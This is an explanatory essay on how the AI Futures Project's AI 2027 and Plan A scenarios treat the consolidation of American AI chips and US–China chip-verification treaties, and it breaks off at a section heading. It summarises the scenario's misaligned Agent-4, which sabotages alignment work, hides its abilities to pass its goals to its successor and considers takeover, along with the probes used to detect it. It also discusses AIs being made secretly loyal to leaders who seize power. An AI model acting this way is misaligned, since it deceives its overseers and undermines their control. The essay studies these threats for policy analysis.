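# Chip consolidation and US–China verification in the AI Futures Project's scenarios and policy proposals

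## The two scenarios and the role of chips in them

The AI Futures Project is a research group that forecasts the development of advanced AI and proposes policies for governing it. Its best-known works are two long scenarios. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, describes the agreement the group would like the two countries to reach instead.

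AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, are central to both scenarios. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the US government moves most of the country's AI chips into a single project, and the US and China later replace their chips under a treaty. In Plan A, the two countries declare their chips and let each other's auditors inspect them. Governments have a practical reason to start with chips, because outsiders can find and count large data centres but can't easily track an algorithm that someone carries in their head.

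### The group and its way of forecasting

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast that anticipated $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips. OpenAI hired him to its policy team a year later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel, the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). His co-authors are Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten; Thomas Larsen; Eli Lifland, a top competitive forecaster; and Romeo Dean, who wrote the supplement on compute.

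The AI Futures Project started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. It also ran tabletop exercises, in which each participant plays a government, a company or another actor and follows that actor's incentives.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said AI 2027 aimed to be as plausible as possible for a story with that much detail. He said vague statements are more likely to be true, but he sees value in specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. In the footnotes to the web edition, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors describe the scenario as something like their mode, the single most likely course. Their median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches top human experts across the board,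 ranged from 2028 to 2035, and most of that range is later than the date in the story.

### Compute, and why chips limit research

Compute is the processing power of AI chips, counted either as a stock of chips or as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) they perform. Chips differ widely in speed, so Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, converts their processing performance into units of one chip, the Nvidia H100. These H100-equivalents most directly measure capacity for training, but Dean also considers them a strong proxy for inference, the running of finished models.

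In the scenario's estimate, China adds 1.5 million H100-equivalents between mid-2025 and mid-2026. About 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s account for 450,000 of them, 2 million domestic Huawei 910Cs for 800,000, and roughly a million weaker, legally imported chips for the remaining 250,000. The smuggled chips are 2% of the total by number but 30% in H100-equivalents.

A stock of chips translates into a size of training run. Late in 2025 the scenario's leading company owns 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The authors assume elsewhere that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a project gets 40% of that in practice. Over 150 days, or 1.3 × 10^7 seconds, the company could therefore perform

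2.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.3 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 operations,

which agrees with the 10^28 that they give for its next model. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. The starting stock looks somewhat high against later estimates of real companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at probably fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with over 1 million of those at Anthropic.

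The AI Futures Project expresses the effect of AI on research as a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which the project estimates at about half of all AI progress; the other half comes from using more compute. It measures relative speed, and the usual limits on progress still apply. For example, if the cost of training a GPT-4-class model has been halving every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, the AIs would run into them after 18 to 36 days.

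A company needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to run the experiments they design. In AI 2027, running the researchers takes relatively little compute. In March 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. The company's algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast. By September, it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times faster. They are equivalent to 15 million researchers working at human speed, but they make algorithmic progress only 50 times as fast. AI 2027 attributes the gap between workforce and progress to a shortage of compute for experiments, since ideas still have to be tested on chips and faster thinking doesn't shorten the tests. It argues that once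 progress is about 25 times as fast, further gains require AIs that choose experiments better than the best humans do.

Much in the scenario depends on this claim. The AI Futures Project accepts that brilliant human researchers have sometimes made up for a lack of chips, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it argues that this stops working once AIs do all the research on both sides, because the side with more chips then has more researchers as well as more experiments. It calls its multipliers "highly uncertain estimates". If experiments turned out to need much less compute than it assumes, a country's share of the world's chips would have less effect on how fast its AI research advances, and moving chips around would achieve less.

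### The plot up to the October 2027 vote

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented the leading American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent, to avoid singling out real companies. OpenBrain focuses on AIs that speed up AI research. Its Agent-1 makes this research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, and Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027.

Export controls leave China with about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, much of it on older chips. The government responds by merging its best researchers into a collective under DeepCent and sending most new chips to one protected site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by copying them in 25 fragments from 25 servers in under two hours.

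The theft gives China a model but no additional chips to run it on. By August, DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks compute, and the multipliers are 10 for China and 25 for America. AI 2027 gives the shares of world compute at that point and puts the Tianwan site at 5 million H100-equivalents, 60% of China's total. The absolute numbers below follow from those shares and the Tianwan figures.

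| August 2027 | Share of world AI compute | Implied H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| US companies combined | 70% | 58 million |
| – OpenBrain | 20% | 17 million |
| – other US companies | 50% | 42 million |
| China | 10% | 8 million |
| Rest of the world (remainder) | 20% | 17 million |

(One footnote to the September chapter credits OpenBrain's project with 100 million H100-equivalents. That is more than the whole world has on these figures, so the shares are the safer guide.)

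America has a large advantage in compute, but OpenBrain's domestic rivals own half of the world's total, while China has committed most of its compute to DeepCent. American officials draw up a contingency plan to hand the rivals' data centres to OpenBrain, and diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like.

In September, Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it, but OpenBrain's safety team has only indirect signs of this. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if the model had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Each anomaly has a possible innocent explanation. AI 2027 says in a footnote that scheming of this kind could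 very plausibly go unnoticed, so the humans in the story are somewhat lucky to see these signs.

A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October. Under pressure from the public and Congress, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would give up the lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which work continues at almost full speed with more safety training and closer monitoring.

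The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, the quick fixes fail, and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against carrying on. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control of AI. The consolidation of American chips and the chip-replacement treaty both happen in the slowdown ending.

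### A forecast the authors do not endorse

The AI Futures Project does not recommend the happier slowdown ending as a plan. In Appendix M, it writes that it does not endorse many of the choices in either branch, although it thinks slowing down was better than racing. In Appendix W, it adds that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its developers intend, and that it "does not represent a plan we actually think we should aim for".

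The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible at each step. For the slowdown ending, it started from the same vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The project found this ending harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad position. The slowdown ending is a conditional forecast, the project's best guess at how people might muddle through if they did. Showing that the consolidation could not happen, or would not protect America's lead, would therefore undermine the forecast, but showing that it would be unwise would not, since the project never proposed it. The project still thinks it is worth discussing whether consolidation is wise, because OpenAI and Anthropic seem to it to be aiming for something similar.

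Appendix M also promised separate recommendations, "quite different from what is depicted here", and pointed readers in the meantime to an op-ed on AI transparency. The AI Futures Project then explained how it would test its own advice in a paper titled *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It asked anyone with a policy proposal to write a concrete, plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step, the writer should ask what happens next and whether every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests.

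One example is legal liability for AI developers, which might prevent some risky product launches but does little in October 2027, when OpenBrain must choose between trusting Agent-4 and letting DeepCent take the lead. The test also changed the group's own plans. The group's draft had the United States and China agreeing to pause before AI reached the level of a superhuman coder. The group noticed that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist, so it added a crash programme to develop it.

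Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is reasonable to demand but does not guarantee a good building. A scenario follows a single path and cannot show which of its details are firm, and someone who writes one at length may come to believe in it too much. A commenter on the post objected that governments often act on ego or whim, which breaks the equilibrium the test checks for. The group had partly allowed for this by asking only that writers give a reason whenever an actor departs from its interests, though that is a demanding condition for a treaty between two governments.

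### Later documents and current timelines

The recommendations arrived over the following year or so:

- **By October 2025:** *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, with the crash programme for verification as an early policy priority.
- **9 July 2026:** *AI 2040: Plan A*. In announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it a recommendation and not a prediction. Its governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.
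- **5 August 2026:** the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, tentative proposals for domestic regulation, including rules on how companies allocate their compute. Pacing means deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability.
- **30 September 2026:** Kokotajlo's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.
- **November 2026:** papers on verified compute allocation disclosure, under which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among uses and an outside auditor checks the report.

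The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends adopting Plan A and predicts the effects of doing so. A claim that the plan's chip inspections would work is therefore a prediction, and it could be wrong.

The AI Futures Project's timeline forecasts have moved earlier again. The group tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The latest forecast, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published on 16 August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is slightly earlier still. It assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

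A simple version of the calculation uses three guesses by Kokotajlo: that AI now makes coding at the leading companies 2 times faster, that the excess of this speed-up over 1 doubles every 5 months, and that the milestone corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. This puts the milestone in the spring of 2028. The full model is more elaborate, and his co-authors are more cautious about its results. Brendan Halstead gives the milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

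The same update compares *AI 2027* with events so far. Progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are included. The update still gives 12% as a reasonable estimate of China's share of world compute, though it lacks good data. It reports no sign that Beijing has merged its AI projects or made acquiring compute a heavy priority, both of which happen by mid-2026 in the scenario.

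## Moving American chips into one project

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its most capable model in the autumn of 2027 and needs another way to stay ahead of DeepCent. In November the President gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' chips. OpenBrain would then decide what those chips run, but few of them would have to move physically. OpenBrain's own data centres already span the country, and fibre links let them work almost as one site, so the rivals' data centres could be connected in the same way.

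Consolidation does not increase the total number of American chips, but the scenario's happier outcome relies on it. It therefore matters how much consolidation would achieve and whether a president could carry it out.

### How OpenBrain loses its lead

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' account, OpenBrain responds to the vote by first locking the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so the copies have to write to each other in English. The safety team then takes frozen copies from different weeks, isolates them and asks each one the same questions about its earlier research. From contradictions in their answers, the team works out that Agent-4 had largely learned to read the inner workings of AI models, and had hidden this so that it could give its own goals to its successor. The company's leaders then shut Agent-4 down.

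The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that staff can read. Agent-4 reasoned in "neuralese", streams of numbers inside the model that people can't interpret, and OpenBrain removes that ability. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because OpenBrain trained it in much the same way as Agent-4, but it can't plot at any length without the staff noticing. The change slows OpenBrain a lot. Safer-1 has barely reached a progress multiplier of 20, whereas Agent-4 had already reached 70.

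With a multiplier of 20, OpenBrain may well be behind DeepCent. In August, OpenBrain's multiplier was 25 and DeepCent trailed by two months, so DeepCent's should have been near 25 by October. This is a rough extrapolation, since DeepCent was also moving at only half OpenBrain's pace. By December, the two companies have AIs of similar capability.

### The bargain with the rival companies

The White House had considered intervening in February 2027, when a staffer's memo set out options up to the full nationalisation of OpenBrain, but the President's advisers from the tech industry talked him out of it. In July, the trailing companies lobbied for rules to slow OpenBrain, but failed because OpenBrain had too much support from the President. In August, officials drew up their plan to take the trailing companies' data centres.

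By November the President needs the cooperation of the trailing AI companies. Their leaders want to keep their power, and they rate OpenBrain's safety record lower than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a "soft nationalization" of their companies in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The President then invokes the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets him direct private industry for national defence. He uses it to shut down the advanced AI projects of the top five trailing companies and to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

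In their footnotes, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the companies' cooperation makes the transfer politically and legally possible. The chief executives don't sue, and they accept token payments instead of holding out for enormous ones. They and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The authors write in a note to the August chapter that the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the executives resisted.

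Those token payments would be for chips worth far more. In late 2025 the scenario's OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or $40,000 each. The transfer gives it about 25 million more. These would have cost $1 trillion at the 2025 price, but replacing them in late 2027 would cost less because chips get cheaper for the same performance.

Whether a chief executive would accept depends on how fast he expects AI to progress. A vote on how to use superintelligence could be worth more to him than full payment for his data centres if he thinks OpenBrain will build it within months, but if he thinks progress will stall, he would see the deal as giving his company away. So the bargain only works if all or most of the leaders of five competing companies already believe something close to the scenario's forecast. That is more plausible after people have watched Agent-4 than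 it is today, but it would still be hard to achieve.

### What the transfer adds

OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, or from about 17 million to 42 million H100-equivalents on the totals implied by the scenario's August figures. The rest of the American industry held 50% and gives up 30 percentage points, three-fifths of its share. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave out the other 20 points because those chips are in small, scattered clusters, run critical applications, or would be too hard to gather and secure to the project's standards.

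The size of the resulting advantage depends on which Chinese chips are counted. In the scenario's main text, almost all of China's compute is working for DeepCent by August, but a footnote puts 60% of it at the protected Tianwan site and another 15% elsewhere, where DeepCent uses it for less important work. By the footnote's figures, DeepCent uses 75% of China's compute, or 7.5% of the world's.

| Chinese compute counted | Share of world | OpenBrain's advantage before | OpenBrain's advantage after |
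|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10% | 2.0 times | 5.0 times |
| All that DeepCent uses | 7.5% | 2.7 times | 6.7 times |
| Tianwan site only | 6% | 3.3 times | 8.3 times |

The transfer multiplies OpenBrain's advantage by 2.5, whichever row one uses. The country's advantage stays at seven to one. The United States gains because its chips now work on one research programme, whereas before, six companies were presumably repeating much of each other's work in secret.

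Consolidation also has a drawback, because six separate companies would try different approaches and a mistake in one would not spread to the others. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention this drawback only for China, where centralisation gives DeepCent better security but also creates a single point of failure that it has to guard with extra checks.

### Why a fivefold advantage yields a small lead

By February 2028 OpenBrain's newest model, Safer-3, has a progress multiplier of 200, and DeepCent-1 has 150. That is a modest advantage given that OpenBrain has five times the compute. In a month, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would make in 200 months. DeepCent would need about 40 days to make the same progress, so on these figures OpenBrain's lead grows by about ten days each month.

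The same authors use a very different rule in an appendix on treaty verification, which estimates that a hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former compute could do research roughly 5% as fast. If speed were proportional to compute and the two sides' AIs were equally good, a project with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute would have a multiplier of about 40 rather than 150.

Of the several things that could narrow the gap between the two estimates, the quality of the AIs is probably the most important. In August, OpenBrain has twice China's compute but two and a half times its multiplier, because it also has the better model. By December, OpenBrain has stopped using that model, and DeepCent, which never slowed down, has caught up. OpenBrain has also had the extra chips for only about three months, and it spent part of that time regaining capabilities it had lost. Safer-2, in January, is roughly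 as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

OpenBrain also devotes more of its compute to safety. One technique Kokotajlo and colleagues say it might adopt is using 40% of its compute budget for alignment training, up from 1%. A company with 20% of the world's chips would then have 12% left for everything else, barely more than China's 10%, while a company with 50% would have 30% left. On this view, the rivals' chips mainly let OpenBrain do far more safety work without falling behind.

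The multiplier also makes the comparison less clear, because it compares each company only with its own speed without AI. A company with five times the chips would presumably be faster even without AI, so the real gap in speed could be wider than 200 to 150. But in August DeepCent's pace and its multiplier were both around half of OpenBrain's, so AI 2027 seems to treat multipliers as roughly comparable between the two countries.

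American cyberattacks, and the precautions China takes against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% in December and 40% in February. The scenario doesn't make clear whether DeepCent's multiplier of 150 already includes this slowdown. If it doesn't, the effective multiplier is 90, and OpenBrain is more than twice as fast. If it does, DeepCent would reach 250 without the attacks and be ahead of OpenBrain despite having a fifth of the chips, so the attacks would contribute more to the American lead than the consolidation does.

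### Whether the ending needs it

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe a version of the slowdown ending without consolidation, but their numbers allow a rough guess. Suppose speed rises as some power of compute. A fivefold advantage in compute that gives a 1.33-fold advantage in speed implies an exponent of

ln 1.33 / ln 5 ≈ 0.18.

With only twice China's compute, OpenBrain would then be 2^0.18 ≈ 1.13 times as fast as DeepCent, which gives OpenBrain a multiplier of about 170. If speed is proportional to compute, as in the appendix on verification, reducing OpenBrain's share of world compute from 50% to 20% would lower its multiplier from 200 to 80.

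| How speed depends on compute | OpenBrain with 50% | OpenBrain with 20% | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly (exponent 0.18) | 200 | 170 | 150 |
| Proportionally | 200 | 80 | 150 |

If compute matters as little as the February figures suggest, OpenBrain keeps a thin lead even without its rivals' chips, gaining about four days a month instead of ten. If it matters as much as the appendix suggests, OpenBrain falls well behind and the scenario's ending no longer works. Both calculations hold everything else fixed, including the quality of the models, so they give the range of possibilities, not a forecast.

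If OpenBrain fell behind, it would have to either drop the slower, readable models and return to something like Agent-4, which leads back towards the race ending, or let DeepCent's misaligned AI move ahead. Relative strength also shapes the later treaty, which gives the American side the larger share because it is more powerful.

Consolidation helps in two other ways that the multipliers don't measure. It removes five domestic competitors that might have raced ahead while OpenBrain was being careful, and it may bring in more alignment researchers. OpenBrain had about ten researchers with real experience of aligning superhuman AI inside its secure project, and hundreds of alignment researchers join between December and January. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the newcomers with reducing groupthink as well as adding labour. They don't say where all the newcomers come from, but the merged companies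 are an obvious source. These researchers may matter more to the ending than the chips do, since Safer-2 is the first of the new models to have the right goals.

### Why China considers war

In December 2027 DeepCent has caught up with the best American AI, but Chinese leaders are more frightened than before. They have a fifth of the compute, and AIs now do all the research on both sides, so they expect to fall steadily behind. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if they can't get that.

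This is the usual logic of preventive war, in which a state that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight now. Taiwan gives China a further reason, because the island's chip manufacturer TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips, and an invasion or a blockade would cut off most of the new supply. China was already preparing to invade, and some of its officials had urged action against Taiwan in August.

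The fear predates consolidation. China seeks an arms control treaty in August, when OpenBrain has only twice China's compute, and American diplomats ignore the request. In the race ending, where no consolidation takes place, the General Secretary still offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. He is three months behind OpenBrain in that ending, and the gap is growing. In the slowdown ending, he has caught up, and then sees the US government give OpenBrain 30% of the world's compute. American officials intend the transfer to make up for slowing down on safety grounds, but Beijing would find it hard to distinguish from a bid to win the race. By February, the President has chosen a strategy of "We win, they lose", and the transfer has become part of a bid to win.

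The same transfer therefore allows more time for safety work and gives China a reason to attack while it still can. The diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate but reach no agreement. The United States tightens its export controls.

### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the act to boost production for the Korean War, according to Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Three of its original seven titles remain in force.

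| Title | What it permits | Possible use in a consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| I | The president can make companies put defence orders ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities | Direct data centres to serve OpenBrain first |
| II (lapsed in 1953) | The president could requisition property | Take the chips outright |
| III | The government can use loans, grants and purchases to expand production | Pay for new chips and power plants |
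| VII | The government can demand information from industry and approve voluntary agreements between competitors | Shield the merged companies from antitrust suits |

The requisition power would have best fitted the August plan to "take" data centres, but Congress let it lapse more than seventy years ago. The president would therefore have to rely on Title I, and in particular on the word "allocate". Telling a data centre whose work to run first looks like allocation, but a court might well find that the word doesn't cover closing a company's AI projects and selling its chips to a competitor. Title I also lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he first finds that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met in a less disruptive way.

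Since the chief executives agree to the deal, the act may matter more for the legal protection it gives companies than for its power to compel them. Title VII protects companies from damages when obeying an order under the act makes them break other contracts, which would help a company that had to cut off its cloud customers overnight. The antitrust defence for approved agreements would help too. But chief executives don't own the chips, and shareholders and lenders would get no seat in the project. Shareholders could sue directors who sold a trillion dollars' worth of equipment for a token sum, and lenders often hold claims on the equipment.

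The Fifth Amendment's takings clause protects owners who refuse by requiring the government to pay just compensation, which courts usually set at market value, for private property it takes for public use. A taking can be lawful even if the property goes to another private company. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed a city to take homes for a private development. The clause therefore might not stop the consolidation, but it would make it extremely expensive.

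The nearest precedent for a flat prohibition is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, which, like the act, dates from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He did not rely on the DPA or any other statute, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to do it. A president in 2027 would have a better argument, because he could at least cite Title I.

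In a footnote about who could stop OpenBrain, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe Congress and the courts as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. But the courts moved quickly in *Youngstown*, where a district judge blocked the seizure within three weeks and the Supreme Court decided the case in under two months. A challenge that began in November 2027 and moved as fast would end in January 2028, before OpenBrain regains its lead. It would need a company or shareholder willing to bring it, and judges willing to overrule a president who tells them that China is about to win.

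Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The 2018 renewal ran until September 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon was threatening to use the powers, so it evidently believed they were still in force. A president could use them in November 2027 only if Congress had extended them until then.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

President Biden made limited use of the act in a 2023 order that required AI developers to report large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

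The threat of February 2026 went much further. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of the company's AI, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Otherwise the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or invoke the DPA to make it tailor its model to military needs. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

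The law did not clearly favor either side. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, concluded that what the Act allows depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help both sides. Bloomberg reported that the dispute risked "a massive legal fight" with a company then worth $380 billion.

Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected to the threat within a day. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren warned that using the act against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support and weaken the country in its competition with China. Congress has to renew the act, so if a president used it aggressively one year, Congress could weaken it or let it lapse the next.

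The episode makes the scenario's use of the DPA more believable, since a government that threatens to use it over the terms of a single contract might well use it when it thinks superintelligence is at stake. It makes the companies' cooperation less believable, because Anthropic resisted a demand that would have left it with its chips, staff and other customers. But Hegseth gave Amodei a choice of penalties, while the scenario's President offers the chief executives a share in controlling the most powerful technology in the world. The scenario's forecast depends on that offer persuading nearly all of them.

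### The scenario's shares and the real ones

China's real share of world compute seems close to its share in the scenario, if the AI Futures Project's current estimate of 12% is right. If China kept that share until November 2027 instead of falling to 10%, the consolidation would raise OpenBrain's advantage from 1.7 times to 4.2 times.

The bigger difference is that China has shown no sign of merging its AI projects. If several real companies share the country's AI compute, each has much less than DeepCent, and an American company might comfortably lead any one of them in chips without taking over its American rivals. The case for consolidation is then weaker, unless China responds by consolidating too.

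The scenario's American figures fit less well. If growth was steady, its world totals of 25 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and 83 million in August 2027 imply roughly 15 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than 4 million between them, which would be about a quarter of the world's compute, or 9% each if split equally. OpenBrain has 20% in the scenario, including the help of a large cloud provider, according to a footnote.

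Much of America's compute belongs to cloud and consumer technology companies outside the merger, which use it for their own products or rent it to others. To collect 30% of the world's compute, the president would probably have to take capacity from those companies and their customers as well as from rival AI developers. More people would then have a reason to sue, and fewer of them would care about a seat at OpenBrain. The share left out, which the scenario puts at 20%, could be much larger.

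### Does the plot favour the leading company?

Some critics think the consolidation shows that the scenario is biased. SE Gyges (2025), in *agi probably not 2027*, reads OpenBrain as a thin disguise for OpenAI and the scenario as a version of OpenAI's pitch to investors. That reading would explain why the government closes OpenBrain's competitors and gives it their staff and hardware, which greatly benefits the company. SE Gyges adds that OpenBrain's American rivals barely appear in the story, while a Chinese rival is always close behind. Chinese AI also always turns out misaligned, so making AI safe and making America win become the same goal. SE Gyges doesn't allege bad faith, and suggests instead that Kokotajlo absorbed OpenAI's assumptions while he worked there.

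In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one of the scenario's authors said he disagreed with most of the essay's criticisms. He thought many people wrongly believed that AI 2027 shows a competent government. He wrote that even the slowdown ending shows a bumbling government "captured and bowled over by corporate lobbyists and CEOs", and he regretted that this had not come through. Another participant called it a misreading to take OpenBrain for OpenAI, but agreed that one assumption stands out, namely that a single American company gets so far ahead that its domestic rivals matter less than China.

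In his reply, the author concedes much of SE Gyges's point, because if lobbyists have captured the government, the plot does serve the leading company. The two disagree mainly about whether the scenario presents this as desirable, and the authors' disclaimers about both endings support him on that. But a reader can fairly ask why a captured government would manage a bargain as delicate as the one with five rival companies. A participant in the same discussion similarly complained that the executive branch shows implausible foresight.

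The assumption of a single leader is a more serious weakness. If two or three American companies were tied in November 2027, the president would have to choose which of them received everyone else's chips. The companies would compete for his favour, and the losers would have less reason to accept token payments. The scenario avoids this problem by giving OpenBrain an undisputed lead.

SE Gyges also thinks the scenario overstates the importance of compute, because if chips decided everything, the Chinese company DeepSeek would not have become prominent and Meta's Llama 4 would have been an excellent model. The AI Futures Project answers that chips will matter more once AIs do the research. That may be right, but nobody can check it until then. For now, Llama 4 suggests that a company can have a great many chips and still use them badly.

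### Who controls the merged project

After the merger, one project controls half of the world's AI compute and the most capable American AI. The Oversight Committee had ten votes in October. It now has five to ten technology executives from OpenBrain and its former rivals, and five to ten officials, including the President.

The committee sets itself several rules. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how the AIs should behave. The AIs must put the committee's formal orders above those of any individual leader, and must not help anyone change the goals of future AIs without permission. To stop members from using AIs to plot against each other, all of them can read the logs of every conversation with the models, except ordinary consumers' conversations.

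In one respect, the merger spreads power out. The Spec had seemed to imply a chain of command that ended with OpenBrain's own leadership, but now a committee of ten to twenty people who don't trust each other has to agree. OpenBrain's return to readable models also helps, because staff can check the models' thoughts for hidden loyalty to one committee member as well as for misalignment.

But those ten to twenty people answer to hardly anyone. Congress has no seat on the committee, and few of its members support the opposition party. The President and several of his allies are on it, and the Vice President is a candidate in that year's election. The committee decides to give both parties equal access to the AI's advice, partly out of principle and partly because members fear that someone would otherwise go to the press. The merger also removed the five competitors with strong AIs of their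 own that a company abusing its AI would have faced, leaving none in the United States.

Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss this danger in an appendix on power grabs. They write that a chief executive who can legitimately give the AIs orders could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, possibly without breaking any law. Armies of drones and robots run by those AIs would then be loyal to him too. The authors also list safeguards, such as training military AIs to refuse to take part in a coup, sharing the most powerful capabilities widely, and allowing their use only when many people are watching. They expect some powerful people to resist such measures and say they don't know who would win.

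In a later appendix on who ends up in charge, the authors argue that the public would eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee would then have to give up its control or use the AIs to end democracy, and the authors consider both outcomes plausible. If a few members plotted to keep power, others might warn Congress, and a divided committee could not turn all the AIs against Congress. If the members stayed united, they could probably keep power indefinitely.

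SE Gyges argues that this buries the main point, because anyone who believed that a large company might soon be able to take over the world should put that ahead of almost everything else. Defenders reply that the scenario devotes two appendices to this question. The authors discuss the danger openly, but their slowdown ending avoids it through what they call luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles". The DPA and the extra chips don't make virtuous people more likely to win, and the transfer closes the rival projects, which would be one of the few remaining checks if virtuous people lost. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's later proposal, keeps many companies at the frontier so that less depends on one committee.

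## The treaty to replace both countries' chips

In the scenario, American and Chinese diplomats discuss slowing AI down together in December 2027 but reach no agreement. Eight months later, both countries are replacing their AI chips under a treaty. The governments trust each other no more than before, but superintelligent AIs now advise both, and the AIs have found a way to bind each other that was unavailable to the diplomats.

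### Why the December talks fail

The diplomats could agree on a pause, a joint research project or an inspectorate, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the main problem is "not technical but political". Neither government wants to appear to give in. Engineers on both sides think the technical checks would probably work, but neither government is convinced they can guarantee the other's honesty.

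The United States acts alone instead. It tightens export controls and requires all chips to carry hardware-enabled mechanisms, devices in or around a chip that report or limit what the chip does. One of these tracks the chip's location, which should make smuggling harder to hide.

Such devices are much less useful for a treaty. Aarne and Petrie (2025) point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a country can enforce its own export controls with devices that other countries don't trust. China could not use the same devices to check American data centres unless it trusted a design its rival had chosen.

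*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar scenario that ends in an agreement. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and an AI that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two sides sign a mostly one-way deal. China can verify that American development is moving slowly, and may also receive older AI models or a share of the economic gains. The deal includes little monitoring of China because China has few chips to monitor.

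A deal like that would address the fear that pushes China towards war in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has five times China's compute. But a president who doesn't want to be seen giving in would be hard to persuade. DeepCent's AI has also caught up with OpenBrain's by December, so the Americans would probably want to inspect China too.

### Four ways to check an agreement

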